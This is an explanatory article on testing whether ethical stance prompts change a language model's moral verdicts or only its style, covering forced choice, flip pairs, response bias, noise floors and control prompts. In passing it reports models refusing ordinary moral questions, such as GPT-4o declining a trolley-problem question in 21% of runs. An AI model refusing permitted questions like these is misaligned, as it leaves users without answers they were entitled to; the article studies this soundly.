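# Measuring whether ethical prompts change a language model's verdict or only its style

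## What an ethical prompt can change in an answer

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a text prompt. Many people ask these models for advice on moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague, whether to lend a brother money, or who was at fault in a quarrel. Some also give the model a stance prompt, which is an instruction to answer from an ethical standpoint. A wise-advisor prompt might read, "Answer as a wise advisor who has seen many such quarrels and wishes everyone in them well." An impartial-spectator prompt might read, "Answer as an impartial spectator would, who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome."

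Researchers write similar instructions. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* offers draft wording for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. The draft describes the model as "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". A related kind of prompt, the persona prompt, gives the model an identity to speak from rather than an ethical standpoint. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, gave models personas that combined traits such as age, political ideology and personality, and asked them who was to blame in everyday conflicts.

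A reply to a stance prompt usually sounds more thoughtful than a reply to the bare question, but it may contain the same advice. Checking whether the advice has changed takes care, because a prompt can alter several things in an answer at once, and readers notice the tone well before they notice the conclusion.

### The impartial spectator and the ideal advisor

The impartial spectator comes from Adam Smith, who wrote in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that we try to see our own conduct as a "fair and impartial spectator" would. Real onlookers often misjudge us out of ignorance or self-interest, so Smith's standard is what a well-informed and impartial spectator would feel, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith's Moral and Political Philosophy*. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth gave a central place in ethics to a related figure, the ideal observer.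 On this theory, calling something good means claiming that a fully informed and neutral observer would approve of it. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* builds a modest version of the theory on Smith's account.

An ideal advisor is a fully informed and perfectly rational version of a particular person, who advises the ordinary version on what is good for them. An observer, by contrast, judges what is right, whoever is asking. A post on the forum LessWrong, which crazy88 co-wrote, traces the idea of an ideal advisor to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and finds a mature statement of it in Peter Railton's work of 1986; Connie Rosati supplied the name in 1995. According to the post, philosophers wanted an advisor because a fully informed self's advice is a better guide to what is good for a person than what that self wants. For example, someone who wants to see a film would do well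 to look up the times. Their fully informed self already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would still advise the ordinary person to do so.

The wise advisor in an everyday prompt, usually an experienced and kindly stranger, loosely resembles Smith's impartial spectator. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Smith held that virtue requires people to "adopt" the spectator's sentiments rather than merely "affect" (pretend to have) them. He was writing about human feeling, but the same risk of pretence applies to any such role. A model given a stance prompt may reach the figure's judgments or only imitate how the figure speaks.

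### System prompts and sampling

A chat model often receives its prompt in two parts. The system prompt, which the developer usually writes, holds instructions for the whole conversation, and the user's message holds the question. A stance prompt can go in either part. *Ethical dilemma navigator*, a sample prompt from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses both. Its system prompt instructs the model to identify ethical principles, explore different frameworks, acknowledge complexity and keep "an objective, non-judgmental tone". The user's message comes from a journalist who has found evidence of government corruption and been offered a bribe to keep quiet. This makes comparison easy, because an experimenter can remove or replace the system prompt without changing the question.

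The sample request also sets a temperature of 1. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and the temperature controls how strongly it favours the likelier tokens. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one.

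Suppose a model is about to write the first word of its answer, with a 60% probability of "No" and a 40% probability of "Yes". At temperature 1, about four runs in ten will begin with "Yes". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are squared to 0.36 and 0.16, then rescaled to sum to 1, so "Yes" comes up about 31% of the time. At temperature 0, the software always takes the more likely token, so every run should begin with "No".

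Runs can differ even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because the chip rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, so an early difference has more room to grow.

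Some models do not accept a temperature of 0. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a software library that connects programs to many models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than its default. An experimenter therefore has to expect some variation between runs. If a model gives one verdict with a stance prompt and another without it, a single pair of answers cannot show that the prompt caused the change.

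### Verdict, commitment, reasons and style

A stance prompt may change an answer's verdict, commitment, reasons or style. The verdict is what the answer concludes, such as which act is right, who is at fault or what to do. Commitment is how firmly the answer asserts that verdict, and its lowest level is abstention, where the answer gives no verdict. The reasons are the considerations the answer gives to support its verdict. Style is everything about the wording that could change while the verdict and reasons stay the same, such as length, tone, layout and hedges (words or clauses that soften a claim, like "perhaps" or "it depends").

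In an everyday case, someone promises to look after a flatmate's cat for the weekend, but a friend then invites them to a birthday in another town. They leave out two days' food and water and go without telling the flatmate. The cat is fine, but the flatmate is furious, and the person asks a model whether they were in the wrong. The table gives a plain answer and four variants of it.

| What differs from the plain answer | Answer |
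|---|---|
| Nothing | No, you were not in the wrong. The cat had enough food and water, and it came to no harm. |
| Style | It hurts when someone we live with is angry with us. Take a moment, and look back on the weekend as a kind stranger might. You were not in the wrong: the cat had all the food and water it needed, and no harm came to it. |
| Reasons | No, you were not in the wrong. You promised to see that the cat had what it needed, not to stay at home, and you kept that promise. |
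| Commitment | You were probably not in the wrong, though it is a close call. The cat had enough food and water, and it came to no harm. |
| Verdict | Yes, you were in the wrong. The cat had enough food and water and came to no harm, but your flatmate trusted you to be there, and you did not tell her that you were leaving. |

The answer that differs only in style sounds the most like a wise advisor and mentions an outside point of view, but it gives the person no more cause to apologize than the plain answer did. The answer with new reasons is harder to assess. It addresses the broken promise that angered the flatmate, but its verdict still favours the person who asked. This might reflect real attention to the flatmate's side, or it might be a cleverer defence of a position the model would have taken anyway, so the reasons in an answer need a separate measurement.

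In the last answer, both the verdict and the reasons change. The reasons usually change when the verdict does, because a new verdict needs something to support it. But a model can also give entirely new reasons for the same verdict.

A hedge may affect only an answer's style, or it may weaken the verdict, depending on which claim it qualifies. The hedge in "The cat was perhaps a little lonely" has no bearing on who was at fault, but the one in "You were probably not in the wrong" makes the verdict less certain. A simple count of hedging words will miss this difference.

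The wording of advice raises the same difficulty. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models flatter and side with their users, includes a test for "suggestive" language. Under its instructions, "You might want to try..." counts as suggestive and "You have to stop spending money on unnecessary things" does not, which is a fair guide to how firmly the model commits to its advice. But "Here are some steps you can take to address the situation" also counts as suggestive, while "Here's a step-by-step approach to resolve this issue" does not. The steps that follow could be identical, so this difference is mostly style.

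A single reply can give a firm verdict on one part of a question and come close to abstaining on another. In Anthropic's example, a journalist asks whether to accept a bribe, publish the story or find another solution. The sample reply goes through four ethical frameworks, weighs short-term consequences against long-term ones, and recommends consulting codes of conduct, legal advisors and trusted colleagues. It says clearly that taking the money would compromise journalistic ethics. It leans towards publishing but never recommends it, and ends by advising the journalist to look for a solution that upholds ethical principles, which could mean publishing or doing something else. Anthropic does not give a reply to the same question without the system prompt, so the example does not show how much of this the prompt produced.

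Some prompts affect all four things at once. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, includes a prompt for a response like that of "a trained moral agent expert". The prompt calls for a thorough weighing of values, which affects the reasons, and for about 500 words in about 20 sentences, which affects style. It also calls for "a distinct conclusion" and "intellectual humility", which may well have opposite effects on commitment. Such a prompt may work well for collecting reasoning to grade. But if it produced different verdicts from the bare question, that difference alone would not show which instructions caused it.

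### Why the difference matters

One reason to use stance prompts is to bring a model closer to idealized values, meaning what people would want or approve of if they knew more and reasoned better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an ambitious form of this idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what an extremely advanced AI should do. It lists three ways to idealize a person's wishes: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge. In one example, a person wants revenge on the Capulet family but would be dissuaded by a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. In another, a person campaigns against green shoes, believing they do it out of goodness of heart, but would stop if they could see how much bitterness was behind the campaign. Both people would reach a different conclusion. A person who still wanted revenge and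 had only learned to speak of it more gently would be no closer to their idealized values.

A stance prompt supplies little of what idealization requires. It adds no facts about the cat or the flatmate. At most, it leads the model to consider arguments it would otherwise have missed, or to weigh what it already has differently. It also provides no method. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (2023) lists as a standard criticism of Smith that there is no clear procedure for questioning the spectator and deciding what to do. A prompt that only names the spectator also lacks this procedure, and a model can adopt a calm, even-handed voice in its place. A developer who reads a few such answers and decides that the model now judges impartially may be seeing only the effect in the second row of the table.

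A changed verdict is not enough either, since, as Arbital puts it, "not every change is an improvement". Impartial standpoints can also lead to different principles. *Justice After Identity* (2026), which places Smith's spectator in a long line of such standpoints, gives the example of John Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of becoming any person in society and maximizes expected utility. This chooser becomes a utilitarian who favours the greatest average welfare. John Rawls imagined a chooser equally ignorant of their own place and arrived at principles that put the worst off first. Two prompts that both call for impartiality could therefore lead a model to opposite verdicts without either answer being careless.

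Ideal advisors have a similar problem. The post that crazy88 co-wrote discusses David Sobel's objection that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person has many idealized selves, who may give conflicting advice. *On the limits of idealized values* raises the more basic doubt that hypothetical selves cannot settle what a person should value unless the person chooses to let them.

Calling a changed verdict an improvement requires a view of the case that is independent of the answer being tested. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) describes one workable method. In one step, a model reads only the advice seeker's post and judges whether good advice would need to challenge their account, on a scale from 0 (no) to 2 (yes, centrally). It also judges whether their own conduct contributes to the problem. In a separate step, a model audits what a response does,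 "separately from how it sounds", without seeing the earlier judgment. The first judgment could be mistaken, but a polished answer cannot influence it because the model making it never reads the answer.

A view of this kind also helps an experimenter recognize cases in which the verdict should not change. If the flatmate had agreed beforehand that two days' food and water would do, the plain answer would have been right, and an impartial spectator would have confirmed it. Current models may often give sound verdicts without a stance prompt, because developers have also used ethical instructions in training. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes one from an early method of training models with AI feedback, which called for the response that was "wise, peaceful, and ethical". A low rate of changed verdicts can therefore mean either that the prompt failed or that few verdicts needed correcting.

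## Asking for the verdict by forced choice

A forced choice is a question that the model must answer by picking from listed options. For the flatmate's cat, it could read: "Was I in the wrong? Respond solely with A or B. (A) Yes. (B) No." The plain answer and the one in a wise advisor's voice both become B, and the answer that faults the person for leaving without saying anything becomes A. A single letter has no tone, layout or hedges, so if a stance prompt changes B to A, the difference cannot be one of style.

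The letter also omits the model's reasons and most of the information about how firmly it would have stated its verdict. "You were probably not in the wrong" and an unqualified no are both recorded as B. An experimenter can recover part of the lost information about firmness by asking many times at temperature 1, because a model's verdict is more settled if it picks B in 95 runs out of 100 than if it picks B in 60. But that share measures how often the model reaches a verdict, not how firmly any one answer would have stated it.

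### MoralChoice and its six question forms

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues surveyed 28 language models by forced choice in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian, and 680 in which neither is. In one hard case that they wrote by hand, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to squander all their money, and you can either let them gamble or freeze their account.

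The researchers put each scenario to the models in three forms. In the A/B form, the model had to choose between two actions by giving the letter of one. In the Repeat form, it had to copy out the action it would take. In the Compare form, it had to answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action over the other. Each form was used with the actions in both orders, making six versions of every question. The researchers collected five or ten answers to each version at temperature 1 and used software to match each answer to one of the two actions. They then averaged the results over the six versions so that no single wording would decide the outcome.

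An average of this kind can hide two very different models. Suppose that a model chooses to freeze the account half the time overall. It may split evenly on every version of the question, or it may choose whichever action comes first. The first model is undecided about the case, and the second is following the order of the options. Scherrer and colleagues told such models apart with entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

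H = −Σ p log₂ p

For two options, H is 0 when the model always picks the same one and 1 when it picks each half the time. The researchers computed the average entropy within versions, and separately how far the versions differ from one another (a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence). When every version has equal weight, a simple identity connects the two:

entropy of the overall average = average entropy within versions + divergence between versions

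For the undecided model the equation is 1 = 1 + 0, and for the model that follows the order it is 1 = 0 + 1. The equation would also help in testing a stance prompt. A prompt that raised only the second term would have made the model more sensitive to wording, which could easily be mistaken for new moral doubt in the overall average.

In the clear cases, most of the models chose the commonsense action. Three small OpenAI models were certain of their answer to each version of a question, but their answers changed between versions, partly because they reacted to the order of the options. In the hard cases, most models were split almost evenly between the two actions, but a few, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, usually favored one strongly. All of these models are now obsolete, and MoralChoice matters mainly for its method.

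### Answers that depend on the form of the question

Later work found that even changing the labels on the options can reverse a verdict. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study by Takemoto that asked models which people a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They replaced Takemoto's labels for the two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", with "(A)" and "(B)" and counted how many valid answers to the same scenario changed.

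| Model | Verdicts that changed with the labels | Scenarios with one verdict across all 16 prompt variants |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2 7B | 53% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 0.01% |
| LLaMa 3 8B | 36% | 1.3% |
| LLaMa 3.1 70B | 20% | 12.6% |

LLaMa 2 mostly picked "Case 1" under the old labels and "(B)" under the new ones, almost regardless of who would die. In Takemoto's scenarios, this habit looked like a set of moral preferences. For example, "Case 1" was more often the option that spared the old, so a model that kept picking it appeared to value the old over the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios, some models showed no clear preference on several of the traits.

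In one of their variants, which comes close to a change of perspective, the model had to choose which case was better "for you" instead of better for autonomous driving. This changed 13.9% of the answers from LLaMa 3.1 70B, but replacing the punctuation between the instructions and the scenario changed about 11%. An experimenter who had tried only the new perspective might have attributed the whole 13.9% to it. Some of these changes would also have occurred if the same prompt had been rerun, since the models ran at temperature 0.6.

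The four models are small or old by current standards, but they could follow the task. They remained highly accurate across the variants when one outcome killed people and the other killed nobody. The wording mattered most in the hard cases, where people would want a wise advisor.

Yes/no questions bring a further problem, a yes-no bias that *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) documented in moral questions. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes how a model asked separately whether it approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it too often answers yes to both or no to both. The effect is far larger than people's sensitivity to framing. It is also stable from run to run, so asking the same question many times does not remove it.

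Changing one phrase in a question can greatly change how often a model says yes. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI reasoning model gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Their prompt named the problem and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" In a March 2026 replication, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich ran that prompt and three variants on four OpenAI models, 100 times each. GPT-4o answered yes to the original question 14% of the time, but 99% of the time when asked whether pulling the lever was "morally permissible".

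Himmelreich attributes the low figure to the advisory phrase "Should I" triggering safety refusals. GPT-4o did refuse the original question in 21% of runs and gave no clear answer in another 48%. But it answered no in 17% of runs and yes in only 14%, so the refusals were not simply replacing yes answers. GPT-4o also answered yes in every run of a variant that kept the question and changed only the introduction, describing the scenario in full instead of naming it. The name "Trolley Problem" may have mattered as much as the request for advice.

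The two questions also differ in meaning. An act can be permissible without being what a person should do, so a consistent adviser could answer them differently. GPT-4o-mini may have drawn this distinction in the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing a man to his death. It answered yes to "Should I" in at most 7% of runs but called pushing permissible in 92%. However, it also answered yes to every version of the trolley question, including one that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may equally have been responding to surface features. A stance prompt can introduce the same ambiguity. If "answer as a wise advisor" leads a model to treat a question about permissibility as a request for advice, the verdict may change because the model is answering a different question.

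Himmelreich also found that the same version of GPT-4o answered yes to an identical prompt 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time on March 14. A team that ran its plain questions one week and its stance prompt the next could have mistaken this drift for an effect of the stance prompt.

### Pairing two opposite questions

Averaging over several forms reduces these problems but doesn't show where they come from. Huang designed a set of questions that separates a model's view of a case from its habits of answering. The study covers 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, with 1.35 million trials in all. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas because some models refused the two about a vet. Each dilemma pits an action that does harm or breaks a rule for the greater good against one that keeps to the rule. The case of the gambling friend is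 not among them but has the same structure, because freezing the account overrides the friend's freedom in order to protect them.

Huang's basic tool is the flip pair, which consists of two questions that differ in one respect. One asks, "Do you approve of freezing the account?" and the other, "Do you oppose freezing the account?" Both accept only yes or no. A model that favours freezing should answer yes to the first and no to the second. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour freezing when "yes" is the way to do so, and p₋ the share that favour freezing when "no" is. Then:

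z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Both z and b run from −1 to 1. Huang uses z to estimate the model's stance, or how strongly it favours one course, and b to estimate its response bias. A model that firmly favours freezing has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 1, so z = 1 and b = 0. A model that answers yes to everything has p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0, so z = 0 and b = 1. A preference moves p₊ and p₋ in the same direction, which changes their sum, while a pull towards the word "yes" moves them in opposite directions, which changes their difference.

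Suppose that an experimenter asks both questions with and without a stance prompt and gets these invented results:

| Measure | Without the stance prompt | With the stance prompt |
|---|---|---|
| p₊ (answers yes to "approve") | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| p₋ (answers no to "oppose") | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| z | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| b | 0.20 | −0.10 |

With the prompt, the share of yes answers fell from 80% to 65% on the first question and from 40% to 25% on the second. An experimenter who asked only the first question would report that the prompt cut support for freezing the account by 15 points, while one who asked only the second would report a 15-point rise. Together, the answers show that the model leans towards freezing exactly as much as before but is less likely to say yes. A prompt that makes a model more reserved could plausibly have this effect without changing its verdict.

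Huang mainly compared forms of the question, not stance prompts, and almost all the requests had no system prompt. The 226 question forms include 12 "persona" forms, but only as an extra robustness check. The idea that z and b can be used to judge a stance prompt is therefore an inference from how the method works, and Huang's figures are not evidence about wise-advisor prompts.

### Word, position and verdict attachment

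The bias b can itself have several causes. In a prompt that ends "Answer only with yes or no", the word "yes" also comes first. A model that favours "yes" may be drawn to the word or to the place. Huang therefore asked each pair again with "no" printed first. A pull towards a place on the page reverses when the order does, and a pull towards a word stays the same. If d₁ is the bias with "yes" first and d₂ the bias with "no" first, then:

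position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off had the largest bias in the study, at −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. Its rates of saying yes to "approve" and to "oppose" added up to only 0.09, where a consistent respondent's would add up to 1. The model's tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of the bias, and its tendency to choose the last option accounted for −0.21, which implies a bias of about −0.49 with "no" printed first. The exact size is uncertain because Huang's software could read complete sets of answers for only 43% of the planned comparisons on this model.

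Swapping the order of the answers cannot show whether a model favours the word "yes" or tends to affirm whatever the question proposes, because "yes" always expresses an affirmative verdict in a yes/no question. Huang separated these with neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Eight versions of each question cover every combination of approve or oppose wording, A or B for yes, and yes or no first. Across the eight, each letter and each position means yes half the time, and a yes favours each course of action half the time. If the model still affirms more often than it denies, the letter, position and course of action cannot be the reason. Huang calls this remaining tendency verdict attachment.

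GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had the highest verdict attachment, at +0.42. It tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it, whichever letter it had to use. On the ordinary yes/no pair with its reasoning off, its bias was only −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, so a conventional check would have rated it among the most consistent models. A yes/no question can hide this tendency to affirm, for example when a bias against the word "yes" cancels it.

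This result depends on how the experimenter reverses the question. Huang repeated the test by rewriting the whole question, as Cheung, Maier and Lieder did. For the gambling friend, that would mean asking "Should you freeze the account?" and "Should you let your friend gamble?" instead of using "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict attachment then fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while its bias towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Neither kind of reversal is a perfect logical opposite, since a person can reasonably neither approve nor oppose. A shift in z under both kinds would be much better evidence for a changed verdict than a shift under only one.

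Reasoning before the answer reduces some of these biases. With a budget for reasoning, Sonnet 4.5's overall bias moved 0.70 closer to zero. Luna's overall bias barely changed with more reasoning, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. A stance prompt that works by making a model consider the other person's side has little chance to work if the model must print a letter at once. A stance prompt that leads a model to reason for longer might also change its answers by weakening a bias towards a word, without changing its view of the case. Models don't always reason when asked to. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no measurable reasoning on 99% of calls. An experimenter should therefore record how much reasoning took place under each prompt.

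### The graded scale and decisiveness

Huang also measured each model's leaning without any two-way choice, by asking for ratings. One question reads, "How morally acceptable is it to...?" and asks for a whole number from 0 to 10. The model rates both courses, each in a separate conversation so that it cannot match one rating to another. Huang used 24 versions, which varied the length of the scale, the wording, the direction of the numbers and the course in question. After rescaling every rating to run from 0 to 1, Huang defined the model's leaning as:

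θ = average rating of the greater-good course − average rating of the rule-keeping course

If a model gives an average rating of 0.65 to freezing the account and 0.35 to letting the friend gamble, θ is 0.30. Subtracting one rating from the other is useful for stance prompts because a prompt that makes the model more lenient about everything raises both ratings and leaves θ unchanged.

Wording affects the ratings too. The estimates of θ typically varied between versions by 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the model, so a shift of 0.1 on a single rating question could easily come from wording alone. But these differences are far smaller than the biases in the yes/no answers, which reached 0.91. The ratings also agreed well with decisions the models stated in free text.

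To connect ratings with choices, Huang used a logistic curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The quantity m is the model's susceptibility to the form of the question, in the same units as θ, and s describes the model's decisiveness. The smaller s is, the more sharply the probability of the choice rises from near 0 to near 1 as θ crosses zero.

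A model with θ = 0.3, no susceptibility (m = 0) and s = 0.1 chooses to freeze the account with probability σ(3), or 95%. If a stance prompt raises s to 0.5, the probability drops to σ(0.6), or 65%. The model rates the two courses exactly as before, and freezing is still its more common choice. But z falls from 0.91 to 0.29, because the flip pair corrects for response bias but not for decisiveness. If the experimenter compared one answer from each condition, the two would differ about 37% of the time. A prompt that calls for humility might have this effect, and the ratings would help distinguish it from a changed view of the case.

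The same curve explains why a bias can go unnoticed. Suppose that m = 0.2 and s = 0.1. In an evenly balanced dilemma, with θ = 0, the model favours freezing 88% of the time under one question and 12% under the other. In a dilemma where θ = 0.8, it favours freezing more than 99% of the time under both. The bias is equally strong in both dilemmas but is visible only in the balanced one. Similarly, a stance prompt that shifts θ slightly would change many choices in balanced dilemmas and almost none in one-sided ones. A low rate of changed verdicts may therefore reflect the choice of dilemmas more than the effect of the prompt.

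Small biases arose for different reasons in Huang's models. GPT-5.4-mini with its reasoning off was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so any susceptibility should have been easy to see, but Huang found hardly any. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and according to the fit, its small overall bias came from two large pulls that cancelled out. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive, with s at 0.03, that small biases were weak evidence about its susceptibility. Across the models, s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 although every call used temperature 1, so s measures something other than the sampling setting.

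The curve was only partly successful at predicting biases on new dilemmas. Huang fitted it to Claude Haiku 4.5 on the original dilemmas and then predicted that model's average biases on ten new ones. The predicted word bias was −0.44 and the measured one −0.49; the predicted position bias was −0.37 and the measured one −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, and for position the old average would have done better than the curve. Applying the curve to a stance prompt also assumes that the prompt does not change how the language model uses the rating scale. θ and s are therefore better for describing a pattern across many dilemmas than for explaining a changed answer to one.

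### What forced choice leaves out

All of these methods assume that one of the listed options matches the model's own conclusion, but sometimes the model would have abstained. Scherrer and colleagues told models before each question not to begin answers with "As an AI language model" or "I cannot". They excluded any invalid answers that remained, and if a model gave no valid answer to a version of a question, they entered 0.5 for each action, which made a complete refusal indistinguishable from an even split. Oh and Demberg discarded replies such as "I cannot choose between the two cases", even though they considered this a good response in principle. Himmelreich counted refusals and unclear answers as separate outcomes and found that they made up most of GPT-4o's replies to the original trolley question. A test of a stance prompt needs to count them too, because the prompt may well change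 how often a model answers.

Forced choice also removes the option to compromise. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, ran a pilot study of altruism in which models could favour themselves, favour others or take a balanced option. Every model took the balanced option every time. Andric then removed that option and gave 24 models choices such as keeping all of $100 or donating all of it. The models chose the option that favoured others between 48% and 85% of the time. The new design distinguishes better between models, but it relies on choices that the pilot models avoided whenever they could. Keeping some of the money and giving some away is a reasonable verdict that many wise advisors would recommend, though Andric treats the middle option as hedging.

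Leaving an option off the list can hide or distort a real effect of a stance prompt. Given three options, a model might freeze the gambler's account in 60% of runs, agree a weekly spending limit with the friend in 30% and do nothing in 10%. Under a stance prompt, the figures might become 20%, 70% and 10%, which is a large change in the advice. If the spending limit were not on the list and the model always froze the account instead, the experimenter would see 90% for freezing under both prompts and conclude that the prompt had no effect. If the model split those runs equally between the other two options, freezing would drop from 75% to 55%, and the prompt would seem to have made the model more willing to do nothing.

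Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, measured how often models choose an alternative to the two original options in a dilemma when one is offered. They wrote or collected two extra options for each of 307 dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept an important aim from each side, and the other reframed the problem, for instance by involving someone the original options ignored. Fifteen models and a group of people chose among all four. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time, and compromise was often more popular than either original option. The exceptions included advice on safety and security, where both people and models rarely chose the new options.

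The models' choices also varied with who had written the alternatives. On average, the models chose an alternative 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose the two kinds at similar rates, 60% and 62%. The two sets of alternatives belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. But a preference for the way GPT-5 writes or structures an option would produce the same pattern, so the style of the options could affect the result even when the reply is a single letter. An experimenter who adds a middle option should keep its wording identical under every prompt and check that the result holds when someone else writes it.

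## Comparing answers with and without the prompt

In the basic experiment, the experimenter gives a model the same dilemmas with and without the stance prompt and counts the flips, meaning the dilemmas on which the two verdicts differ. The temperature, the options and the reasoning setting stay the same. Because a model's answers can change within days, as Himmelreich found with GPT-4o, it is safest to alternate the two conditions within one session.

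Some verdicts flip even when nothing has changed, so the experimenter asks the question twice without the stance prompt. The share of verdicts that flip between those two runs is the noise floor. If 8% flip on a rerun and 9% flip with the stance prompt, the experimenter has little reason to attribute any of the flips to the prompt.

### Why each dilemma needs several runs

Two bare runs and one stance run give a noise floor, but they make a weak test. Suppose that a model faults the person who left the cat with probability p on the bare question and q with the stance prompt. Then:

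chance that two bare runs differ = 2p(1 − p)

chance that a bare run and a stance run differ = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If p is 0.95, two runs without the prompt differ 9.5% of the time. A stance prompt that lowers the probability to 0.5 raises that rate to 50%, which is easy to see. But if p is already 0.5 without the prompt, the second formula gives 50% for every value of q. The prompt could make the model return the same verdict every time, and the flip rate would still be 50%. With p at 0.6 and q at 0.8, the flip rate is 44%, which is below the noise floor of 48%, even though the prompt has made the model much more likely to find fault.

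Running each condition ten or twenty times lets the experimenter compare the share of runs that reach a given verdict, for example 60% without the prompt and 80% with it. The experimenter can also take the majority verdict in each condition and count the cases where the two differ. The noise floor must then be calculated from majorities too, because a majority of ten runs varies much less than a single run.

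### Control prompts

Besides its ethical instruction, a stance prompt adds text to the question, gives the model a role, and usually makes the answer longer and more reflective. A control prompt shares some of these features but lacks the ethical instruction, so it shows how much of a change would have happened without that instruction. The table shows the share of answers that fault the person asking, using invented results for a set of quarrels like the one about the cat.

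| Added to the question | Answer of any length, verdict last | One-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 31% |
| Neutral text as long as the stance prompt | 32% | 31% |
| "Answer reflectively and at length." | 42% | not applicable |
| Impartial-spectator prompt | 45% | 33% |

The first and last rows of the middle column differ by 15 points, but the other rows suggest that very little of this difference came from the ethical instruction. An experimenter who had only the first and last rows would attribute all 15 points to the impartial spectator prompt.

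Adding neutral text shows how a longer prompt alone affects the answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) put short, unrelated stories before moral questions, including those of MoralChoice. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. In MoralChoice's clear cases, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the better action than no story did. Compared with a neutral story, the drop was at most 9 points in any of the four models. At least two thirds of the drop that seemed to come from unpleasantness in Llama therefore also occurred with a neutral story.

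A neutral control can also make an effect look larger. On a different set of questions, unpleasant stories raised Gemma 3 4B's likelihood of calling an action wrong by 48 points compared with no story and by 53 points compared with a neutral story. Three of the four models in this study were very small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, so these effect sizes may not apply to current models.

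The best neutral text has the same grammatical form as the prompt it replaces. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, asked models which of two groups of people to save and added cues such as a survey in which people preferred saving one group. In the matched control, the survey instead found that one group "listen to more jazz music" than the other. The real cues usually had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant ones. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, which was influenced more by the jazz survey than by the survey about saving people. For an impartial-spectator prompt, a matched control might be "Answer as a keen gardener would, who knows the soil and has no plans for the weekend."

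Several neutral texts are better than one, because any single text may have its own effect. Blandfort and colleagues found that adding the false sum "2 * 3 + 4/2 = 111" reduced GPT-5.2's preference for saving the poor by about 11%.

The instruction to answer reflectively and at length controls for reasoning as well as style. A long answer that ends with the verdict gives the model room to work through the case first, which alone can change its conclusion. With no ethical instruction or other added cue, the models that Blandfort and colleagues tested picked the larger group in 82% of cases with reasoning off and 97% with reasoning on. In the invented table, asking for a long, reflective answer accounts for 12 of the 15 points. Since the word "reflectively" is itself faintly ethical, a further control could ask only for a 200-word answer.

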